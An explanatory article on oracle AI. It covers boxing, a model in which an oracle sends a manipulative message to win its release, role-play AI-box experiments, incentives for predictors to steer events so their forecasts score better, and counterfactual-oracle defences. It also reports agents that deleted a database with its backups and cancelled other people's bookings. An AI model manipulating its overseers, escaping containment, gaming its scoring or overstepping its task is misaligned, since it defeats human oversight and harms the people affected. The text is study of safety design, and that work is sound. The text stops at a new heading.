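# Oracle AI: designing questions so that a system only predicts

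## What an oracle is and how an answer can do harm

In artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only through its answers, and they find that even such a limited system is hard to control. The word has an older, unrelated meaning in the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that solves a problem in one step, even if no algorithm can solve it (Arbital, an online reference work).

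The definition doesn't require any particular level of ability. A pocket calculator is an oracle, and a superhuman one at arithmetic. The literature is mostly about systems that could answer questions on almost any subject, with far more knowledge than the people asking.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two other kinds of system. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be far in the future. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, reports Bostrom's view that each kind could more or less do the work of the others. For example, someone who asks an oracle for a blueprint and then builds the machine gets much of what a genie would have delivered. The three differ in who acts and in how often a person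 has the chance to stop the action.

Today's AI agents are closer to genies than to oracles. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. An oracle with the same knowledge could have told the user about this trick, but the user would have had to cancel the reservations.

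The boundary between oracles and genies is not firm. Arbital classifies oracles as genies because answering a question is one more task that a user can set. A distinction between two kinds of oracle, which Bostrom's chapter also draws, matters more for safety. An oracle may be a tool with no more purpose than a calculator, or it may be an agent with its own goals that can act only by answering. The two could give identical answers for years, but only the agent has a reason to care what people do after reading them.

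In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give two reasons to prefer an oracle: a question-answering system affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals. Armstrong adds an argument about values in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. Accurate answering takes far less description than a full set of human values, so Armstrong estimates that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he warns against reading the estimate too literally. That caution is warranted because a short specification can still be hard to meet, and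 "answers accurately" doesn't specify whether the system gets its answers right by describing events or by influencing them.

### Why a restriction to answers is not enough

People ask questions so they can act on the answers. A perfectly accurate oracle can therefore do harm if its owner asks how to make a weapon or ruin a rival. Changing how questions are designed cannot prevent this misuse, because the system is working as its builders intended.

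Other harms come from the answers themselves. Armstrong's companion paper describes a hypothetical oracle inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in a concrete bunker, with no moving parts under its control and explosives around it. Researchers call this kind of confinement "boxing". Boxing is worth doing because it closes the physical routes out, but the oracle can still send text to its readers. A very capable system could use that text to persuade, bribe or threaten them. The system could also supply a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or make itself so necessary to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

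The evidence that persuasion of this kind can work is thin. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran informal role-playing experiments in which he played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive ten dollars for keeping him in. In three of five attempts, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. Five games between people with ten dollars at stake can't establish how often an AI would succeed, and a gatekeeper in a game knows that letting the AI out won't kill anyone. The results are still some evidence against assuming that a person who has resolved to refuse will keep refusing.

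An oracle can also do harm without being hostile. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will fail, investors may withdraw their money, and the company may fail as a result.

### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model the danger as a single decision. A person asks a question, and the oracle outputs one of o₁, o₂, …, oₙ or e. Each numbered output ends the episode and earns the oracle the reward for that answer. The output e is a message that leads, through persuasion or trickery, to the oracle's release, which carries a strictly higher reward than any other outcome. An oracle that maximises reward and knows which output is e will therefore pick e whatever the question.

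The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke chose to be pessimistic. Nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily they could manipulate people, so the model assumes that the oracle has unlimited intelligence and at least one message that would manipulate its reader. A design that is safe under those assumptions should also be safe with weaker systems. The model gives no evidence that a message like e exists, but it helps designers see what they can change. They can remove e from the possible answers by permitting only a few vetted ones, or they can leave it there and remove the incentive to choose it by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

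An oracle may choose e even if it is unsure that e will work. Suppose, for illustration, that release is worth 1, a good answer 0.9 and a failed escape attempt 0. The oracle should then try e only if it puts the chance of success above 0.9. But if e is also a good answer, one that informs its readers and also inclines them to give the oracle more freedom, a failed attempt still earns 0.9, and any chance of success above zero makes e the better choice. Manipulation that does not make an answer less accurate is the hard case, because a check on accuracy will not find it.

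The model also assumes that the oracle chooses its outputs to obtain reward. A system trained only to predict need not do this. For example, engineers fit a weather model by reducing its errors on past data, but the finished model computes a forecast from today's readings without comparing what would happen if people believed the forecast with what would happen if they ignored it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build on this difference. They argue that predicting what agents will do is different from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed, and propose instead to train a predictor so that it is unlikely to form preferences about outcomes.

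Yudkowsky long ago objected to the idea of an oracle without goals, in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reprints. He argued that an AI has to decide what to learn, distil what it observes and pick a good answer out of an enormous space of bad ones, which takes a powerful optimisation process with a target. He is right that something must search hard for correct answers, but whether that search also covers the effects of giving an answer seems to depend on how developers train the system. Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden optimiser could in principle arise inside a trained network, and their paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data without supplying a finished algorithm. Their proposal shows that the escape model does not cover every oracle, but not that a very capable predictor will have no goals.

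### Paying for an honest forecast

Most oracle designs score answers so that the oracle does best by answering honestly. The standard way to do this predates concerns about AI and applies to any forecaster, human or machine.

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that some event will happen. Let F = 1 if the event happens and F = 0 if it does not. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is −(F − r)². This is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, with a minus sign so that higher is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that is certain and wrong scores −1.

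Now take a forecaster who believes that the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects a score of −0.09 seven times in ten and of −0.49 three times in ten, which averages −0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she does better when the event happens and a good deal worse when it does not:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
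|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

A little algebra shows that this is no accident of the numbers. For a forecaster with belief p, the expected score is −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which rearranges to

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report r appears only in the first term. That term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what she believes. The second term is the penalty for the event's uncertainty. At p = 0.7 it is −0.21, whatever she reports.

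A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports her true belief, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If we replace the squared distance with the plain distance, −|F − r|, the same forecaster expects −0.42 from an honest report of 0.7 but −0.30 from claiming certainty, so the rule rewards her for overstating her confidence.

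There are many proper rules, and they extend to quantities such as prices, where the honest report is the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the general recipe, which takes any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards and rewards a report r with g(r) + (F − r)g′(r), where g′ is the slope of g. This reward is the height at F of the straight line that touches the graph at r, so the forecaster's average reward is the height of that line at the expected value of F. The line lies below the graph everywhere except where it touches, so she does best by reporting the expected value, which makes the line touch there. With g(r) = r², the reward is the quadratic score plus F², a term that depends only on the outcome.

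The proof has two limits. First, small departures from honesty carry only a small penalty. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected score by 0.0025. If anything else in an oracle's reward depends on what its readers do next, a tiny gain there can outweigh that loss, and in the escape model the gain from release exceeds any possible score. Second, the proof assumes that p stays fixed while r varies. This is a safe assumption for tomorrow's weather, which forecasts do not affect, but a forecast can move a share price. When p changes with r, the forecaster can change the term p(1 − p) through its report.

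### What a designer can choose

In the wide sense that the designs require, a query consists of a question's wording, the world it is about, the answers it permits and the method of scoring them. Everitt and colleagues give the example "What will the price of a particular stock be in a week?", which doesn't specify the world. An oracle could give three different correct answers, one for a world where traders have seen the forecast, one for a world where nobody has, and one for a world where the company dismisses its chief executive tomorrow.

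The more freedom an oracle has in how it answers, the more it can convey besides the forecast. An essay on the company's prospects has far more room for persuasion than a price rounded to the nearest dollar. According to Armstrong's companion paper, an oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would probably need far longer to persuade someone to let it out. Letting it state a probability to three figures raises that risk, though the owner then needs to ask fewer follow-up questions. Even the shortest answers can influence people through their content.

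Besides choosing a proper scoring rule, the designer must decide what counts as the true outcome, when to determine it, and whether the oracle is rewarded for each answer separately or accumulates reward over many answers. If reward accumulates, the oracle may earn more in total by giving a worse answer now to be in a better position later.

An answer affects the world through its readers. The forecast will move the price less if one analyst reads it in private than if a newspaper prints it, and not at all if it goes only to an automatic checker that shows it to nobody. Readers can also test the answers. Armstrong suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given time, and checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. The testers would choose which answers to check at random, after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot behave well only where it expects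 a check. This would give a good estimate of its reliability on questions of that sort, but people most want an oracle for questions they cannot solve, and applying the estimate to those is an extrapolation.

How an oracle is trained largely determines how much the other design choices have to achieve. Developers may train it on a fixed body of data, or they may keep adjusting it according to how its published forecasts turn out. The second practice can favour versions whose forecasts help bring about what they predict, even if no version planned to do so. The designer also has to consider these choices together. If the oracle is scored on its total over many questions, limiting it to a list of individually harmless answers gives little protection, because a sequence of those answers can spell out a message that no single answer could carry.

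## How scoring for accuracy can reward influence

The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence what happens. This assumption often fails when people act on an oracle's answers.

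A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces "performative" to "performative utterance", a term from the philosophy of language for a sentence that does something by being spoken, such as a promise. Some performative predictions make themselves less likely to come true. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic take other roads, so the jam may never form. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can lead a government to order social distancing, which keeps cases down.

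Other predictions make the predicted outcome more likely. Consumers who read that prices will rise may buy early and push prices up. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe the same effect in credit scoring, where a poor score makes borrowing more expensive and so makes the borrower more likely to become insolvent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes further and treats every prediction about people as performative, which is probably too strong because many forecasts never reach anyone who could act on them. But the forecasts people most want from an oracle are the ones they intend to act on.

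### The reaction function

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, represent a forecast's influence with a reaction function f. If an expert, human or machine, announces the probability p for an event, the event then has probability f(p). The expert knows f, but the person asking does not. If the expert is unsure how readers will respond, f(p) averages over their possible responses.

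An answer p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after the expert announces it. A reaction function can have several fixed points or none, but a function with a single fixed point is enough to show the problem.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People are more willing to pledge money to a campaign they expect to succeed, so if the oracle announces probability p, the campaign's actual chance of success is f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p. That chance is 40% if the oracle announces 0 and 80% if it announces 1. The self-consistent answer, where the announced probability equals the actual one, solves p = 0.4 + 0.4p, which gives p = 2/3.

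Under the Brier rule, the expected score is still the sum of two penalties, one for inaccuracy and one for the event's uncertainty:

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second penalty was constant while forecasts had no influence, but now it depends on p:

| Announced probability | Probability afterwards | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.240 | −0.250 |
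| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | −0.208 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | −0.200 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that success is certain, even though the campaign then fails one time in five. With this reaction function, the expected score simplifies to −0.2 − 0.2(1 − p)², which rises until p = 1. That announcement is false, so it isn't strictly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The oracle gives up some accuracy but gains more by making the event easier to predict.

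The oracle can improve its score by moving slightly away from the honest answer. If it announces 0.70 instead of 2/3, the inaccuracy raises its penalty by only 0.0004, while the fall in uncertainty lowers it by about 0.0046. The reduction grows roughly in proportion to the size of the step, while the increase grows only with its square.

Scoring for accuracy can reward influence because even an honest forecaster scores better on some events than on others. Under the Brier rule, an accurate forecast has an expected score of −0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that every such rule gives higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme. A forecaster who can change the probabilities therefore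 gains by pushing them towards certainty.

The scoring rule rewards certainty whether the outcome is good or bad. A weaker campaign with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, for which the self-consistent answer is 1/3, mirrors the first example. The oracle now scores best by announcing that the campaign will certainly fail, which cuts the campaign's chance of success from a third to a fifth, even though nobody gave the oracle the goal of making it fail.

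Hudson's extreme example is that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one. A system scored for accuracy would therefore have an incentive to cause deaths if it were powerful enough to choose such outcomes. This doesn't show that publishing a probability could cause a death, and in most real cases the reaction function would limit what the oracle could gain.

### How far the best report can stray

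Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent answer is that probability, but under which a different forecast scores higher. They can do this even with a reaction function under which any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the event's probability.

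The proof idea in the supplement to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* starts with a world where every report comes exactly true, so f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, and some report closer to certainty scores higher than the chosen one. The proof then tilts the reaction function very slightly, so that only the chosen report remains self-consistent. The scores hardly change, so the report closer to certainty still scores higher, even though it is no longer honest.

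This proves that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. A second theorem shows that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, then with probability one, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal. A report can be both only if the gain from influence is zero at the self-consistent answer. Under the Brier rule, this happens if that answer is exactly one half or if the forecast has no influence at that point, and a random draw almost never produces either. The theorem doesn't cover reports of 0 and 1, which can be both self-consistent and optimal because nothing scores higher than a perfect forecast.

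An optimal report that is almost never exactly honest might still be very nearly honest, so the size of the error matters more in practice. Let L be the greatest slope of the reaction function, which is 0.4 in the crowdfunding example. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier rule, Oesterheld and colleagues' bounds say that the best report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

and, if L is below 1,

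|p − p*| ≤ L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|,

where p* is the self-consistent answer. The first inequality limits how wrong the report is about the event, and the second limits how far it lies from the report that would have been honest. For L = 0.4 and p = 1, the limits are 0.2 and 1/3. The crowdfunding oracle reaches both exactly, since it announces 1 when the truth is 0.8 and the self-consistent answer is 2/3.

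Weaker influence distorts the report much less. If the slope is 0.1 and the self-consistent answer is still 2/3, the best report is about 0.69. Under an ordinary scoring rule, a forecast may therefore be nearly honest if a few analysts read it in private, but may not be if it appears on the front page of a newspaper. The bounds are useful only with an estimate of L, though, and the person asking usually doesn't know the reaction function.

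For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, given a limit on L. The general bound on the error is L times the slope of the honest forecaster's expected score, divided by that score's curvature. In an exponential function, the ratio of slope to curvature is constant and shrinks as the exponential gets steeper, so a steep enough exponential makes the bound small everywhere. But the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. The researchers also prove that every rule with a comparably small error has this problem, and that the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

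With three or more outcomes, even this demanding remedy fails, because some error remains under every proper scoring rule. When influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to L. In a separate model that includes audits, Chan (2022) found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result for classical scoring rules, without restricting how a forecast may affect the event.

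Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best reports numerically. For yes-or-no events with straight-line reaction functions, the worst errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the worst error fell, because the event's probability followed the report so closely that even an extreme report was nearly accurate. Very strong influence can therefore produce a small error, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much an oracle is steering events.

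They then generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes, 948 of which their program solved within its time limit. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities, roughly the effect of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 away from the self-consistent answer. The position of the self-consistent answer affected these errors more strongly, though less reliably, than the strength of the influence did. These figures are for an ideal expert in randomly generated worlds, so they are a reason to take the problem seriously but not an estimate for any real forecasting system.

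### Whether training would produce a steering oracle

All these results assume an expert that chooses its report to maximise its expected score. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they represent an oracle's situation as a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another runs from that state to the reward. Their theorem then implies that the system can have an incentive to influence the world. But a diagram of the objective doesn't show what a trained network has learned to do.

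Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. They call it hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training.

The most common way to train a predictor does not seem to expose it to this incentive. Suppose that the crowdfunding oracle starts by announcing 0.5 for every campaign of a certain type, and 60% of them succeed. Its developers fit it to those results, so it announces 0.6, and 64% succeed. After the next round it announces 0.64, and 65.6% succeed. The announcements converge to 2/3. At each step, training compares the forecast with outcomes that have already happened, and does not measure what would have happened if the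 oracle had announced 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent of this sort, in which small adjustments reduce the error on fixed data, leads to self-consistent answers under suitable conditions. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* reports that if there are several such answers, the one the system reaches depends on where training started and on the details of the procedure. The oracle still influences events in this case, but it doesn't choose its answer in order to influence them.

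Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* turns the dispute over what such a machine would do into a story about a predictor. An engineer in the story argues that the machine has no notion of its answer separate from the event it expects. "The probability of the event given that I predict it" would therefore reduce to the probability of the event given itself, which is always one. On this view, the machine cannot calculate how its predictions affect events, which it would need to do to manipulate them.

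The argument is persuasive for a simple predictor, but it depends on how the machine represents itself. A reply by John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a machine that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail only where this improves its predictions. Such a machine might examine itself closely, or it might treat itself as one more object in the world. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, raises the possibility that a machine without self-awareness could still make self-fulfilling prophecies if it believed that extremely good predictors exist. If it expected their announcements to come true, it could reason about the effect of an announcement without knowing that the announcement was its own.

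### Four ways the incentive could get in

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to. The most direct is internal search, in which the system compares many possible reports and picks the one with the highest expected score. Developers might build a system that does this, or training might produce a network that does. Once such a system had learned the reaction function for the crowdfunding campaign, it would arrive at the answer of 1 by calculating expected scores.

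Selection by something other than gradient descent can reward influence without the system calculating its effect on readers. Suppose developers run many copies of the crowdfunding oracle, give each its own set of campaigns, and keep the copies with the best scores. A copy that always announces 1 averages −0.200 and would be kept over an honest copy that averages −0.222, even if neither knows that readers exist. Hudson notes that economic competition could have the same effect, for instance if customers kept buying from whichever forecasting company had the best record.

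Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection in small simulations. They compared ordinary gradient descent with population-based training, which runs a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In one test, a learner had to forecast two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the right forecast for each was zero. The researchers set up the test so that a forecast above 0.5 for one quantity made the other less variable at the next step, and therefore easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent kept giving the right forecast. Population-based training with large populations often produced learners that falsely forecast a value above 0.5 for the first quantity.

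A second test used a game in which each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should never have cooperated. A basic learning algorithm behaved as intended, but population-based training again often led to cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, without any selection among copies. A Q-learner tends to repeat its moves, so in most rounds where it cooperated, it had also cooperated in the round before and was receiving the benefit. It therefore credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

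The researchers also simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which articles users would click. With population-based training, it became more accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The additional drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, so the better predictors exploited it. Rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but did not work well for the recommender.

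Krueger and colleagues kept these simulations simple and built the opportunity for influence into each of them. The learners also gained by making later tasks easier, whereas the crowdfunding oracle gains on the forecast it announces. The experiments still show, as the theorems cannot, that a change in the training procedure can make a well-behaved predictor exploit its influence, even if the performance measure stays the same. Any proposal for a predictor with no stake in outcomes has to cover how developers select among models as well as how they score them.

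Hudson's third pathway is generalisation from historical data. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, examine it in most detail. They consider an oracle trained on past events that its own answers could not have affected. At least three policies fit such data equally well. The first predicts what would happen if nobody heard the answer. The second predicts what will happen once people have heard it, and reports that probability truthfully. The third gives whichever answer will earn the highest score. All three give the same answers on the training data, so developers can't tell from a low training error which policy the network has learned. The differences appear only after release, when people begin to read the answers.

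Rubi and Johannes illustrate the last difference with an event that has two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%. A score-maximiser picks 80%, which has the better expected score because it is further from 50%. A truthful reporter has no preference between the two, so something else must determine which one it gives. The same training data would also fit an oracle that later acted to make its earlier forecasts come true, because it had no chance to do so when it was trained on historical records.

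They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answers when choosing them, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make one more likely. They are more hopeful about truthfulness. A score-maximiser has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to announce. Since that second step never improves the score on historical data, training may favour the simpler policy of reporting the estimate.

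That is a reasonable argument against the most worrying policy, but it doesn't help to choose between an oracle that ignores its readers' reactions and one that truthfully accounts for them. It also applies only while the extra calculation brings no benefit. The calculation becomes useful if developers keep training the system on the results of published forecasts, using a method that can link a forecast's publication to its effects.

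In the comments, a reader objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, caring about each prediction separately. One author agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in the training encourages it and that nobody could yet guarantee or test for it. Myopia also would not change the crowdfunding case, because the oracle there gains on a single forecast.

Hudson's last pathway is that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating. The assurance that gradient descent gives would then not apply, but we can say little more until someone specifies the process.

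Large language models fall between these cases. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these models are usually trained to minimise the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper. The text a model learns to predict at this stage is already fixed, so its predictions cannot change the right answer. Rubi and Johannes ask how such a model will generalise when it has information that people will act on its forecast, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled this question. Some models in Hudson's experiments had learned manipulative behaviour, but in a toy environment that rewarded it.

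A direct test would ask a language model for the same forecast under two conditions, one where readers will see the answer and one where they will not. The researchers would know the reaction function. When it had readers, a truthful model would move to a self-consistent answer, and a score-maximiser would go past that answer towards certainty. If the model did not go past it, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to work out how readers would react. To avoid this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues kept their tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed could be expected to act on it.

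## Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

An oracle that is rewarded only for answers nobody reads should have nothing to gain from influencing anyone. Hiding every answer would make the oracle useless, so Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a few answers at random and scoring only those. They call this design a counterfactual oracle because its best answer describes a world in which nobody saw that answer, even though people usually do.

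### How the design works

Suppose someone wants to know F, the price of a share in three months' time. The procedure has four steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place. The chance might be one in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, looks up the share price three months later in a source fixed in advance, and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

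The reward is therefore I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure takes place and 0 otherwise. On average, an answer o earns

P(E) × (the expected value of S(F, o), given E).

The oracle can't change P(E), so it does best by maximizing the second factor. Given E, nobody has read o, so the share price doesn't depend on o. This meets the condition for a proper scoring rule, so the best answer is the expected value of F given E.

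The crowdfunding campaign's chance of success was 0.4 + 0.4p after the oracle announced p, and an oracle scored on published forecasts did best by announcing 1. Suppose instead that the oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, which happens 1% of the time, and that the campaign has an even chance if nothing is published. Under the Brier rule, the oracle's average score for announcing p is then −0.01 × [(p − 0.5)² + 0.25]. Announcing 0.5 gives −0.0025 and announcing 1 gives −0.005, so the oracle announces 0.5.

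The same reasoning applies to the escape message e. If people read it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, and if they don't, the message has no effect. But the design only removes the reward for manipulation. If two essays are equally accurate and one would also manipulate its readers, the reward doesn't favor either.

A lower chance of erasure doesn't change which answer is best, but it reduces how much the oracle loses by giving a worse one. At a rate of one in a hundred, the small penalty for a slightly dishonest answer becomes a hundred times smaller on average. Even a very small incentive that the designers overlooked could then outweigh the incentive to be accurate. The random device must also be independent of the events the oracle predicts. If erasures happened mostly on quiet trading days, the oracle would learn to predict that trading will be quiet.

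Armstrong and O'Rourke don't limit how much information an answer can contain. The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, as long as a single erasure event covers all of them. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. One suitable reward for an erased answer is 2o − o² if the named outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't, where o is the stated probability. If the oracle names an outcome with probability p and reports that probability honestly, its average reward is p². It would get 0.25 for naming an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.3, so it names the most likely one.

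### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see the forecast, investors and consumers respond, and the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took the company's identity as input, forecast the profit, and received feedback only when its forecast was erased.

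During training, the network's mean squared error fell to zero in episodes where its forecast was erased. The error stayed above zero in the other episodes because the network was forecasting what each company would have earned without a forecast.

Company 20, for example, earns 6 if the oracle announces nothing. Its profit after an announcement is 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the forecast:

| Forecast announced | Profit afterwards |
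|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read that forecast. Only a forecast of 10.5 stays correct after people read it, since x = 4.2 + 0.6x has no other solution. In general, when people see the forecast, a perfectly trained network underestimates a company's profit by 30% of what the company would have earned if nobody had read it. If people ask about each company equally often, the mean squared error is about 19 in the episodes where they see the answer.

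The experiment shows that a network can learn the unread answer from erased episodes alone. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system that was looking for ways to manipulate people. A network this simple would probably not have steered the companies under ordinary training on published results either. For company 20, its answer would have drifted towards 10.5.

### Other versions of the design

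Everitt and colleagues describe the erasure as the toss of a biased coin that puts the system into one of two modes. In "read mode" people read the answer and the reward is always zero. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. In their causal diagram of an ordinary oracle, the problem was that the answer could affect the state of the world, which in turn affected the reward. Read mode removes the link from the world to the reward, and reward mode removes the link from the answer to the world. The system therefore can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world.

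*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea without a coin. It uses a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. The diagram specifies what the oracle should be rewarded for, and the coin gives developers a practical way to measure it.

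The design is close to familiar practice in present-day machine learning. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that an "erasure" means that the developers have selected the current episode for training. They determine the correct answer without letting the oracle's output affect it, compare the output with that answer, and adjust the network. They keep training the oracle while it is in use so that it can adapt when the world changes.

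The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the same scheme, for systems that people supervise, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any case may be chosen for training, but only after the system has responded to it. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases it trains on don't noticeably differ from the cases where people rely on it. Good behaviour in training is then strong evidence of good behaviour in use, though a fault that appears once in a million answers would probably still not show up in a sample of a few thousand.

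Random selection also helps with a problem that Rubi and Johannes found. Historical data can't distinguish an oracle that predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer from one that predicts what will happen after people read it. In erased episodes, the two score differently. For company 20, an oracle that reports the self-consistent answer predicts 10.5, but the company earns 6, and training corrects the error. The oracle can't avoid the correction by answering differently in erased episodes, because it has no information about which episodes will be erased. However, an oracle that pursues reward also answers 6, so erasures don't distinguish it from one that simply predicts.

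Christiano had asked whether the design needed a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it did not, and that a plain sequence predictor, which continues a record of past events, could also give counterfactual answers. If the record marks each erasure, the operators can add the mark to the latest entry and ask what comes next.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in a model, so no real answer has to be erased. The oracle learns a model of the world from observation, then builds an altered copy for planning in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle displays. It works out which answer would be the best prediction in the copy and shows that answer to people in the real world.

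But the oracle then has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received answers to other questions. If an answer about rainfall has no bearing on a share price, the price should end up where it would have if people had seen a blank screen. That seems reasonable for unrelated questions, but someone has to judge which questions are unrelated, and the result can't be checked directly without real erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version allows that check because it does erase some answers, but people then can't use those answers.

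### Having people do the work after an erasure

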